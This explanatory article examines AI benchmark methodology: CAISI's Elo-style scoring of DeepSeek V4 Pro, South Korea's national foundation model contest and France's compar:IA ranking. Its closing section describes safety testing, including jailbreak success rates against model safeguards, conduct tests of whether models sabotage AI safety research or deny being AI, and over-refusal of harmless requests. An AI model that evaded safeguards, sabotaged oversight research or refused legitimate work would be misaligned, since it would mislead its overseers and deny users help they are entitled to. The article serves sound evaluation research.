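CAISI built two of the less familiar tests itself. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The challenges come from a training platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes.

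CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as held-out and uncontaminated. It has never published PortBench, but the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are only semi-private.

CAISI says it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6 varies so much across the nine tests that an evaluator who could drop three after seeing the results could make DeepSeek look nearly equal to Claude or far behind it.

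### Why a plain average misleads

GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the run. If CAISI had simply averaged the scores it had, GPT-5.4 mini would have had 72.8% on eight tests and DeepSeek 72.1% on nine. GPT-5.4 mini would have come out ahead only because its average left out the hard puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. On the eight tests both models took, DeepSeek averaged 75.4% and scored at least as high as GPT-5.4 mini on each.

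*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports, based on simulations, that plain averages can fail badly when results are missing and the tests differ in difficulty, and that the two conditions together do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The paper recommends publishing rankings based on item response theory alongside the averages.

Item response theory accounts for how hard each benchmark is, so leaving out a hard one does not raise a model's score. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

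The method also allows comparisons over time. CAISI's chart of progress combines results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older tests that its results table no longer shows. The old and new tests can be linked because some models took both.

However, 35 models are not many for estimating the difficulty of a task. Even if all 35 attempted a task and each had an even chance of solving it, the standard error of its estimated difficulty would be about 59 points on CAISI's scale. Errors of this size make the estimates for individual tasks imprecise, but they largely average out over hundreds of tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used simulations under 18,000 conditions to test when this kind of estimation works. It found that standard methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and that faster methods could produce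 unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were close together. CAISI has not said which method it uses.

### What the points mean

CAISI reports ability in Elo points, a unit borrowed from chess ratings. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a difference of 200 multiplies them by √10, or about 3.2. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of three to one. If two models differ by D points, the ratio of their odds is

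10^(D/400).

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times as high. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over DeepSeek corresponds to odds 3.1 times as high, and GPT-5.5's 261-point lead over Opus 4.6 corresponds to odds 4.5 times as high. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
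|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 43% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

The 460 points would hardly matter to a company that mostly gives its model easy work, but one with hard tasks would find that GPT-5.5 solves six times as many of them.

The scores come with 95% intervals. DeepSeek's is ±28 points, the precision that about 590 perfectly matched yes-or-no tasks would give. The standard error is 28/1.96, or 14.3 points. One unit of ability (θ) is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so the standard error is 0.082 units. That takes total information of 1/0.082², or about 148, and each matched task supplies 0.25.

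Real tasks are rarely so well matched. The three mathematics tests have 143 problems, and DeepSeek solved about 96% of them, so they supply at most 143 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 5.5, of the 148 units. Most of the precision must come from the harder benchmarks.

The intervals also leave the order of the two lowest models slightly uncertain. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points if the errors in the two scores are independent.

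### What one number hides

One can also calculate the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to DeepSeek's from their percentages on each benchmark. The ratio is about 5.1 on the hacking tasks, 4.5 on PortBench, 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2, 3.4 on the SMT problems and 2.3 on GPQA-Diamond. It is 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4 on FrontierScience and exactly 1 on the PUMaC problems. OTIS-AIME has no ratio because GPT-5.5 got everything right.

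None of these ratios is close to 14, but they don't contradict it. The 14 is the ratio of the odds on a single task, while benchmark percentages pool tasks of different difficulty, which shrinks the ratio. Suppose DeepSeek solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 1% of those in the hard half. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99.2% of the easy ones and 12.4% of the hard ones. The overall scores would be 45.5% for DeepSeek and 55.8% for the other model, which gives a ratio of 1.5, the same as on SWE-bench Verified.

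The variation between benchmarks is more informative. Some of it comes from how widely the difficulties vary within each test, and some from chance, since a model that solves 96% of 55 problems fails only two. But difficulty cannot explain why one model leads on some benchmarks and trails on others. Under the one-parameter version, Opus 4.6's 199-point lead means it should beat DeepSeek on every benchmark, apart from chance, but DeepSeek beat it on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Any one of these leads could be chance, but the results together suggest that DeepSeek is at least as good at mathematics and clearly worse at hacking, porting software and solving visual puzzles, a pattern the combined score cannot show.

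The weights add to the problem. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and splits it equally among the domain's benchmarks. If only the nine benchmarks are counted, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking tasks each have 20% of the weight because each is the only test in its domain, while PortBench has 10% and each mathematics test has less than 7%.

Areas with the same official weight can also differ in their influence on a model's score. As in adaptive testing, the information in an answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is at most 0.22 for the hacking tasks, where DeepSeek scored 32%, and 0.04 for mathematics. Hacking could therefore have more than five times the influence of mathematics on DeepSeek's score.

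The one-parameter version requires each task to end in success or failure, but a PortBench program may pass only 44% of its hidden tests. CAISI does not explain how it converts these partial scores, although it says elsewhere in the evaluation that its method for comparing costs cannot yet handle them.

### A score that CAISI partly estimated

CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 hacking challenges, used the fitted statistical model to estimate its results on the rest, and marked the resulting 32% as "imputed". For example, if CAISI had run 100 challenges and DeepSeek had solved 30, DeepSeek's estimated ability and the known difficulty of the other 185 might imply that it would have solved 61 of those, for a total of 91 out of 285, or 32%.

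This is cheaper than running every challenge, and fairer than using the raw percentage if the 100 were unusually easy or hard. But the estimate is less certain, because the standard error would be about 4.7 percentage points with 100 real answers, compared with 2.8 for all 285. CAISI has not published the number of challenges it ran. When it reprinted the results in July 2026, it gave standard errors for the other models' hacking scores but not for this model's.

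The estimate also depends on which ability score CAISI used. If that score came from all five domains and DeepSeek is worse at hacking than at mathematics, the predictions would be too generous. A score based only on hacking tasks would avoid this problem but be less precise.

It is unclear from CAISI's description whether the fit used only the challenges DeepSeek attempted or also counted the predictions as real answers. If it used only the attempted challenges, the imputed percentage does not affect the 800 points. If it also counted the predictions, the interval of ±28 is too narrow.

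### Two months or eight

CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding an American model with a similar score and looking up its release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The margin of error on the scores is too small to explain the difference between two months and eight. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, as the comparison implies, the gap between it and Opus 4.6 is about 200 points, seven times DeepSeek's margin of ±28. The choice of benchmarks mattered far more than random variation in the answers.

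CAISI shows the two readings in a pair of charts. One covers the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, and the other, according to its caption, covers tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI therefore chose the tests in the second chart by their results, although the 800 points come from the whole suite. A reader who sees only the charts would think the two sets of tests differ more than they do.

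DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. ChinaTalk's writers thought the model felt further behind than that.

Other estimates fall between the two readings. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites an Epoch AI index in which open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Two months earlier, the institute's American counterpart had charted the gap as widening.

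The gap has since changed again. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported that restrictions on renting advanced chips and tighter protection against copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. These figures concern newer models, so they can't be used to check CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

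### Whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed both the size of the gap and the trend in CAISI's chart. It cited the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly constant, and said that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

Both charts could be right, because they use different scales. Suppose one model scores 50% and its rival 60%, and a year later they score 85% and 95%. The gap is ten percentage points both times, so an index that averages percentages would show it as steady. But the ratio of the rival's odds of success to the first model's grows from 1.5 to 3.4, or from about 70 points to 210 on CAISI's scale, so an Elo chart would show the gap widening.

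Changes in the tests can also stretch a scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' results on the old and new versions of METR's test of long tasks, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Each doubling of that length on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If an Elo scale stretched by the same amount when its benchmarks changed, a gap of 400 points would become 480 without any change in the models. Costa calculated that about 30 models would have to take both versions to reveal a distortion half that size.

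CAISI changes its benchmarks often. Only four of the eight benchmarks that NIST listed for CAISI's earlier evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking were used again in the DeepSeek evaluation. By July 2026, CAISI had added a test of writing software exploits and dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only abstract reasoning benchmark, on which DeepSeek had one of its worst results. Even if an evaluator fixes its benchmarks before each evaluation, changing them between evaluations can change the measured gap between models.

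### What the critics say about the tests

Brand and Lambert attribute most of the gap to three benchmarks: the hacking tasks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They object that CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks, that outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The percentages support their attribution, since these three benchmarks have the largest odds ratios between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. The three also make up half of the official weight.

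The result may still be right, because these are the tests on which models had the most room to differ, and developers were least able to train on two of them. SWE-bench Verified is public and has many faulty tasks, so a seven-point lead there could reflect a much larger difference in skill. On PortBench, which also tests software engineering, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 34 points.

PortBench's secrecy is harder to defend. Outsiders cannot check whether its hidden tests reject working programs, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did. The secrecy also does not protect against every developer equally. According to its July assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached the American ones through cloud services, so the American companies, unlike DeepSeek, may have had a chance to see the tasks. There is no evidence that any company used the tasks in training.

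Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's standard scaffold and its fixed budgets, which were one million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking challenges and half that for SWE-bench Verified. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate software, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Brand and Lambert argue that simple set-ups underrate models, and cite the porting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another with a million changed lines. GPT-5.5 passed 78% of PortBench's hidden tests, so the benchmark's results don't imply that such work is impossible. But a better scaffold might raise some models' scores more than others', and nobody has shown which country's models would gain most.

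The disagreement is about what the score should measure. Costa counts CAISI's fixed scaffolds and budgets as a strength, because a change in the score then reflects the model. Epoch AI's index instead takes each model's best score on each benchmark from any setting, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). That comes closer to a model's best performance, but it favours models tested in many settings, because the best of many attempts includes more luck. A buyer who plans to use Claude Code would learn more from a test in Claude Code than from either score.

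The two critics draw different conclusions. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones than the benchmarks suggest. Lambert also finds the benchmarks imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead.

CAISI partly addressed the criticism. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning, and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result to check its set-up for errors. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both performance and price per token. DeepSeek's costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved.

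Its promise to choose the benchmarks in advance guards against dropping tests after seeing the results, but not against picking tests on which American models were already known to do well. Publishing a dated list before testing would let outsiders check the promise, but they would still have to judge whether the list was fair.

### The missing explanation of the method

In May 2026, CAISI said it would release a fuller account of its method "in the near future", but it apparently had not done so by early December. A one-page appendix to the July assessment of GLM-5.2 adds some details, such as that CAISI fits straight trend lines to each country's leading models, starting with OpenAI's o1. The appendix does not explain how the weights enter the fit, how CAISI calculates the intervals or how it handles partial scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*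 (2026), updated in August, refers readers to "prior published reports" for the method.

Two other documents could be mistaken for the promised paper. In February 2026, before CAISI made the promise, NIST's *New Report* announced guidance on using statistical models in AI evaluation. As Costa explains, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions the set represents. Readers of the DeepSeek evaluation cannot tell which of these the ±28 describes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026) is a request for comments on a draft about a different subject, measuring how much AI helps people do things.

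The full account may not be published soon. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. That request came after the DeepSeek evaluation, so it is not evidence of interference in the 800 points, but outsiders' ability to recalculate them now matters more. To do so, they would need the formula and all 35 models' answers to each task.

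## Treating developers, languages and countries fairly

CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro may have done some harm to the company's reputation, but DeepSeek was not competing for a prize. South Korea uses evaluation scores to decide which companies get publicly funded computing power. Its Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to build a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones. It picked five teams and planned to eliminate some in each round until two remained. Each team that survived the second round, in August 2026, gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* put the cost of renting them at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team.

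### How the ministry divides 100 points

In both rounds so far, benchmarks have counted for 40 points, a panel of ten experts for 35 and users for 25.

According to Digital Today, the benchmark points in the first round came from three sources. Thirteen well-known international tests counted for 20 points. Five tests that compared each team's model with the foreign model it aimed to match counted for another 10. The last 10 came from a benchmark by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. It covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts. Korea's AI Safety Institute helped to test reliability and safety.

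For the second round, the ministry replaced the international tests with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, worth 25 points, and raised the NIA benchmark to 15 points. The NIA's test now had seven parts, including Korean and instruction following. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) describes the NIA test as a check on how well models handle Korean language and culture, which the international index does not measure.

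The experts read each team's technical reports and training logs, then score its strategy, results and likely benefit to the wider economy. In the first round, the users were 49 AI specialists, many of them heads of start-ups. The second round added 185 members of the public, who controlled 10 of the 25 user points.

So only 40 points come from the model's answers to fixed questions. Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, argues that the expert assessment is really a business evaluation. The experts praised Upstage, a start-up, for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with a Korean chip designer, neither of which makes the model more accurate. The ministry replies that the project exists to get Korean AI into use and that the teams agreed to the criteria. Getting Korean AI into use is a reasonable aim for industrial policy, but it means the final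 order is not a ranking of the models.

### Why Naver Cloud went out

LG AI Research won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage also scored high enough to qualify, but NC AI did not. The ministry then disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's main search engine, because its model was not independent enough.

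Naver used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process. The ministry allowed teams to borrow open-source designs, but they had to reset the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and train them again from the start, which Naver had not done. The rule is meant to give Korea models it can keep developing and controlling whatever a foreign supplier decides, and has little to do with quality.

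The project notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean team developed itself from design through pre-training, rather than a foreign model that the team trained further. This leaves room for argument about whether a model with a few borrowed parts qualifies. The two eliminated teams had ten days to appeal, but Naver accepted the decision and said it would not return to the project.

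The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, so it opened an extra place. Critics objected that it was changing its own rules. In February, the start-up Motif Technologies narrowly beat Trillion Labs for the place, according to ZDNet Korea's *[독파모 4파전] 독자성 잣대 세분화…8월 2차 평가 '진검승부'* (2026). The ministry judged the applicants mainly on their ability to build an independent model and left evaluation of the model itself until summer. Motif started a month later than the other teams but got the same six months of development time.

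The choice of judges drew criticism in parliament. Five of the eight people who assessed the applicants for the extra place had judged earlier stages, and three had judged the round that eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Both companies were entitled to apply again and would have faced some of the same judges. Nobody has shown that this affected the outcome. The agency that administers the project had other people to choose from, since 57% of the 7,521 people registered with it had not judged anything in five years.

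### Why Motif went out

On 13 August, Artificial Analysis published its scores for the four models in the second round. Motif scored 47 out of 100, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Five days later, the ministry eliminated Motif. The full results came out on 27 August, and 송's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* lists them item by item. Seoul Shinmun, a national newspaper, printed the same totals.

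| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Specialist users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points. The ministry seems to have divided each index score by four. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's unrounded score as 47.4, and a quarter of that is 11.85, which rounds to the published 11.9. The other three scores fit the same rule. Before the full scores came out, Park suspected that the NIA benchmark had offset most of the lead, but the table rules this out because LG and Motif were only 0.1 apart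 on that benchmark.

Dividing the index score by four gives full marks only for a score of 100, but the best model in the world had 63 at the time and would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points. Another scale could have changed the result. The government estimated that a team needed about 57 on the index to reach the project's 95% target. If 57 had earned full marks, LG and Motif would have finished within about 0.2 points of each other. If the best team in the contest had earned 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have had 78.9 points and LG 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated.

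The user score separated the teams most, with a range of five points, compared with 4.1 for the index, 2.4 for the experts and 0.7 for the NIA benchmark. The ministry was right that the public panel did not decide the outcome, since Motif would still have come last without the public's points. It would also have come last, by 0.3, without the experts' points. But if neither panel's points had counted, Motif would have come second, 0.1 behind Upstage, and LG would have come last.

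### Whether users should know who made the model

The users knew which company had made each model. Motif, which is much less well known than LG or SK Telecom, argued that this could have influenced the scores they gave. The ministry had rejected blind testing since the first round because a tester can often identify a model by asking it the right questions, according to ZDNet Korea.

The evidence is mixed. Upstage is also a start-up, and its user score was within a point of LG's. Motif's model also had faults in Korean. *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) describes how a public trial version in July garbled a line of the national anthem and mixed meaningless English words into the lyrics. But Upstage advanced even though its trial version also got the anthem wrong.

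There is some reason to worry that company names could sway the public panel. About 1,400 people applied to join, and the ministry screened out block votes for particular companies, according to 세계일보's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*. The ministry chose testers at random by age and sex, but this cannot remove loyalties that led people to apply.

The ministry could measure the effect of the names by showing them to half the panel and hiding them from the other half. With 185 people, and if individual ratings of the gap between two models had a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about ±0.9. The public rated Motif 1.9 points below LG, so the experiment would probably show whether names explained most of that gap.

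### What the ministry published, and the objection

On 18 August the ministry named the three surviving teams and gave only averages and the gaps between first and fourth place. On 20 August it added the top score in each category and the team that earned it. It released everything on 27 August, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed, according to 최, 안 and 서 (2026) in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

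The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reported that the ministry said it had withheld the scores because of "potential direct and indirect harm to companies", and because the project was meant to build up an industry rather than rank firms. A low score could scare off customers, but the public was paying for the prize and the losers were already known. Park reported a tip-off demanding nine disclosures, including the conversion formula, the distribution of the experts' marks and the rules on the experts' conflicts of interest. The August release gave the scores and, indirectly, the formula, but not the experts' individual marks.

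Motif first accepted its elimination, then filed an objection, which it made public nine days after the result. It asked for detailed scores, the reasons for the experts' marks and a reassessment, but said it would not rejoin the contest whatever the answer. In particular, it asked how LG's model could come last on the index and first with the experts. Part of the explanation is that 15 of the experts' 35 points were for expected benefits and plans to contribute to the wider economy, up from 10 in the first round.

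The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. An official told 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, that the review would focus on whether the procedure had been improper. On 10 September, Motif learned it had lost. According to ZDNet Korea, the notice gave no specific reasons, and the ministry said it would explain them separately.

### The final round

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to finish their models, and the ministry plans to choose two winners in mid-February. In early November, the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide both company and model names from the users. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, quoted an industry source who said the talks were moving toward hiding them, but the ministry had not confirmed this.

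The ministry had doubts about the contest. In August, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier could suit a field that changes every three to six months. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, described how the ministry was reportedly reviewing by late September whether to hold the last round, before Bae promised to complete it. The government also plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate programme for more powerful models from March 2027. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes a Korea University professor who expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer the stronger model if that programme succeeds.

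The two winners of the last round will get the first offer to take part in the new programme, according to 이 (2026) in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. This could make the last round matter more.

### Why a translated test is a different test

Most well-known benchmarks are in English, and translating one can change what it measures. Korea's separate national benchmark reflects this problem, which affects every country that tests models in another language.

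If a school mathematics problem about apples at $1.25 each is translated literally into Korean, with a price of 1.25 won, the apples are unrealistically cheap. Converting the price to about 1,700 won fixes this but changes the arithmetic and perhaps the difficulty. Instruction-following tests in English may ask for a reply in capital letters, which the Korean alphabet does not have. Pronoun tests are hard to translate because Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. Some tests ask the model to supply the missing last word of a passage. Korean sentences normally end with a verb, so the missing word is no longer the name or object that the English test was built around.

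*Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tackles this with Korean counterparts of six English tests, including GSM8K, WinoGrande and IFEval. The suite has 9,396 items. Its designers chose one of three methods for each test:

- They translated and localised the items, and experts reviewed the result.
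- They wrote the items directly in Korean.
- They adapted some of the original items and redesigned others around features of Korean.

For the multiple-choice tests, they also calculated a second kind of accuracy, meant to show whether a model picks an option because of the question or tends to pick that option regardless. This is a sensible precaution, since Luo and colleagues found that some models did far better when the right answer was A than when it was C.

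The strongest model varied by task, and larger models did not always do better. Different scoring methods could also lead to different conclusions about the same task, so the designers recommend reporting the scoring procedure with every result. A contest that reduces Korean ability to a single score out of 15 hides this variation, and the teams' scores on the NIA benchmark have so far differed very little.

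A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it handles that country's language. According to 이, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored lower on Korean professional knowledge than Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in the company's own technical report. Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty ranking of mathematics problems carried over only partly between languages, so the operator of an adaptive test in Korean should not use difficulties calibrated in English.

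### France's public comparison site

France avoids translation by letting people write their own questions. Its Ministry of Culture opened the website compar:IA in 2024, partly to collect data on what French speakers want from AI. Visitors vote between two unnamed models, as on FlagEval-Arena. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates the energy each answer used.

In November 2025, the site published a ranking calculated from these votes with a Bradley–Terry model. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first, ahead of American models that beat it on most international benchmarks. Critics mocked the result and suspected the state of promoting a national champion. The operators replied that the ranking measures the preferences of the site's visitors, not technical ability.

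The reply is fair, and the blind format means that patriotic voters could not just pick the French company. But other things could have helped Mistral, such as a tone or layout that suits French readers, or a shortage of hard questions. On FlagEval-Arena, adjusting for length and formatting changed the order at the top of the table. The French site publishes its votes, so outsiders can make similar adjustments themselves. Many readers will take any official table of AI models as a list of the best ones, so the operators needed to put their explanation next to the ranking from the start.

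### Operators with something to gain

BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory train models as well as testing them, unlike the French and Korean ministries. Critics have three main concerns about combining these roles. First, staff who build a model may have seen the test questions, or may know what kind of question their colleagues like to write. Second, the operator knows how to get the best results from its own model. Such knowledge can affect scores, as when Z.ai's recommended prompt raised its model's scores by 5–10% in CAISI's mathematics tests. Third, the operator decides which results to publish.

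On the other hand, people who train models usually know the most about testing them, and a laboratory that rigged a leaderboard would risk its reputation with the developers it wants to attract. BAAI avoided the conflict of interest in its tables for image models by leaving out its own models.

Governments may want their own country's companies to win, and critics suspected a political motive behind CAISI's DeepSeek result. Korea's ministry pays the contestants, scores them and wants to report that the policy is succeeding. When it announced the second-round results, it said that Korea had strengthened its place among the top three AI powers. Still, it let an outside company award a quarter of the points, and that company's index showed that no Korean model had reached the 95% target.

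Comparing results from evaluators in different countries can reveal a home advantage. Suppose an evaluator in country A puts A's best model six points ahead of B's, and an evaluator in country B puts B's model two points ahead. If both favour their own country's model equally, each is biased by four points, and A's model is really two points ahead. But the same pattern would appear if neither were biased and each tested in its own language. Both evaluators would have to run both sets of questions to tell these explanations apart.

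An employee of one of the three finalists told 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, that benchmarks should count for less, because even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular tests. This may be true, but the finalists also have an interest in the change, since all three scored lower than Motif on the index. The ministry is consulting them on the new weights.

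### Checks on bias

Committing to the rules in advance stops an operator from adjusting them to suit the results. Korea's ministry says it discussed the second-round criteria with the teams several times and that none objected to the final version. But the commitment has to come early and cover details such as the conversion formula and what happens when a team passes on points but fails on independence. In November, less than three months before their deadline, the three finalists still did not know how the ministry would score them. The ministry wants to keep adjusting its goals as the technology changes, and it could do so fairly by fixing the rules at the start of each six-month stage.

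Published records let outsiders look for errors and odd patterns. In August, second place was 0.9 points ahead of third, and the gap between those two places will decide who wins in February. If one expert in ten marked a team nine points lower than the other experts did, that would cause a gap that large, and only the individual marks, with the names removed, would reveal it.

Training records could also help to settle the dispute over whether teams tuned their models to the index. Motif acknowledged buying data related to the index but denied cramming for it, according to Kim. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation, but it can see only a model's answers, not its training data. The expert panel is better placed to check because it already reads training logs.

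Outside replication is a stronger test because it doesn't depend on the operator's own account. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on the public parts of an index. User tests are harder to repeat because the result also depends on the website and tools around the model. One specialist quoted in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, proposes recording exactly which model version and system the users tried, so that others can check the result later. Another wants to replace general impressions with figures such as response time and running cost.

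An appeal lets a developer force a second look at its result. Korea's process has a deadline, and the ministry said it would finish it before setting the criteria for the next round, so a successful complaint could still have changed those criteria. But a review that focuses on procedure is unlikely to overturn a questionable judgement by the experts, and if the rejection comes without reasons, the developer can't tell what to correct or dispute. Ideally, people who took no part in the original marking would hear the appeal and publish their reasons. Operators that test foreign models without being asked could do something similar by sending the developer the settings and transcripts before publication and printing its reply alongside the results.

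## Testing safety as well as capability

South Korea's contest, like most rankings of AI models, mainly rewards usefulness. Governments also want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power company's computers, whether it would refuse to, and whether it might cause damage nobody asked for. Testers call this safety testing, but it covers four kinds of test, and a high score means something different in each.

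### Four kinds of safety test

A harmful-content test gives a model plainly worded improper requests, such as a request for a message to bully a classmate, and counts how often the reply is acceptable. MLCommons' AILuminate includes many questions of this kind, as does the safety part of the University of Hong Kong's ranking. A high score means the model behaves well towards people who ask openly, but it can also mean the model refuses too much. Suppose a tester asks 500 harmful questions and 500 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Model A refuses 490 of the harmful ones and 150 of the harmless ones, while Model B refuses 470 and 10. On the harmful questions alone, A scores 98% and B 94%. Over all 1,000 questions, B responds properly to 96% and A to 84%.

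A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections hold up against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round them. The protections include the model's training to refuse and, on a company's own servers, filters that check requests and replies. Testers usually report the share of jailbreaks that succeed, so lower is better. MLCommons now tests the same system with and without jailbreaks, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety under ordinary questioning and resistance to attack as separate properties.

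The results in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) support that separation. One DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, failed on about 12% of direct requests and 45% of requests that used jailbreaks. Some models that had looked safe also failed far more often under attack, while the failure rates of Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to zero. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, covers only weapons and hacking. It found large differences in protection between the two subjects and between companies, so a single safeguard score could hide a weakness in either subject.

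A dangerous-capability test measures how much harm a model could do without safeguards. For closed models, testers usually arrange for the developer's filters to be turned off. A high score is a warning, although a company might also choose a high-scoring model to find security holes in its own network.

A conduct test gives a model a job and checks whether it does anything it shouldn't, such as cheating or breaking a rule to finish sooner. AISI, the UK institute, has tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety and whether they admit to being AI when a user asks.

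| Test | What it measures | What a high score means | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content questions | Replies to open requests | Good behaviour with ordinary users, perhaps with too many refusals | MLCommons, HKU Business School, COMPL-AI |
| Safeguard evaluation | Resistance to people who try to get round the protections | Strong protection, unless the score is the attackers' success rate | CAISI, AISI, FAR.AI, MLCommons |
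| Dangerous-capability test | Harm the model could do without protections | Greater risk if the protections fail | CAISI, AISI |
| Conduct test | Rule-breaking that nobody requested | Few lapses in the situations tested | AISI |

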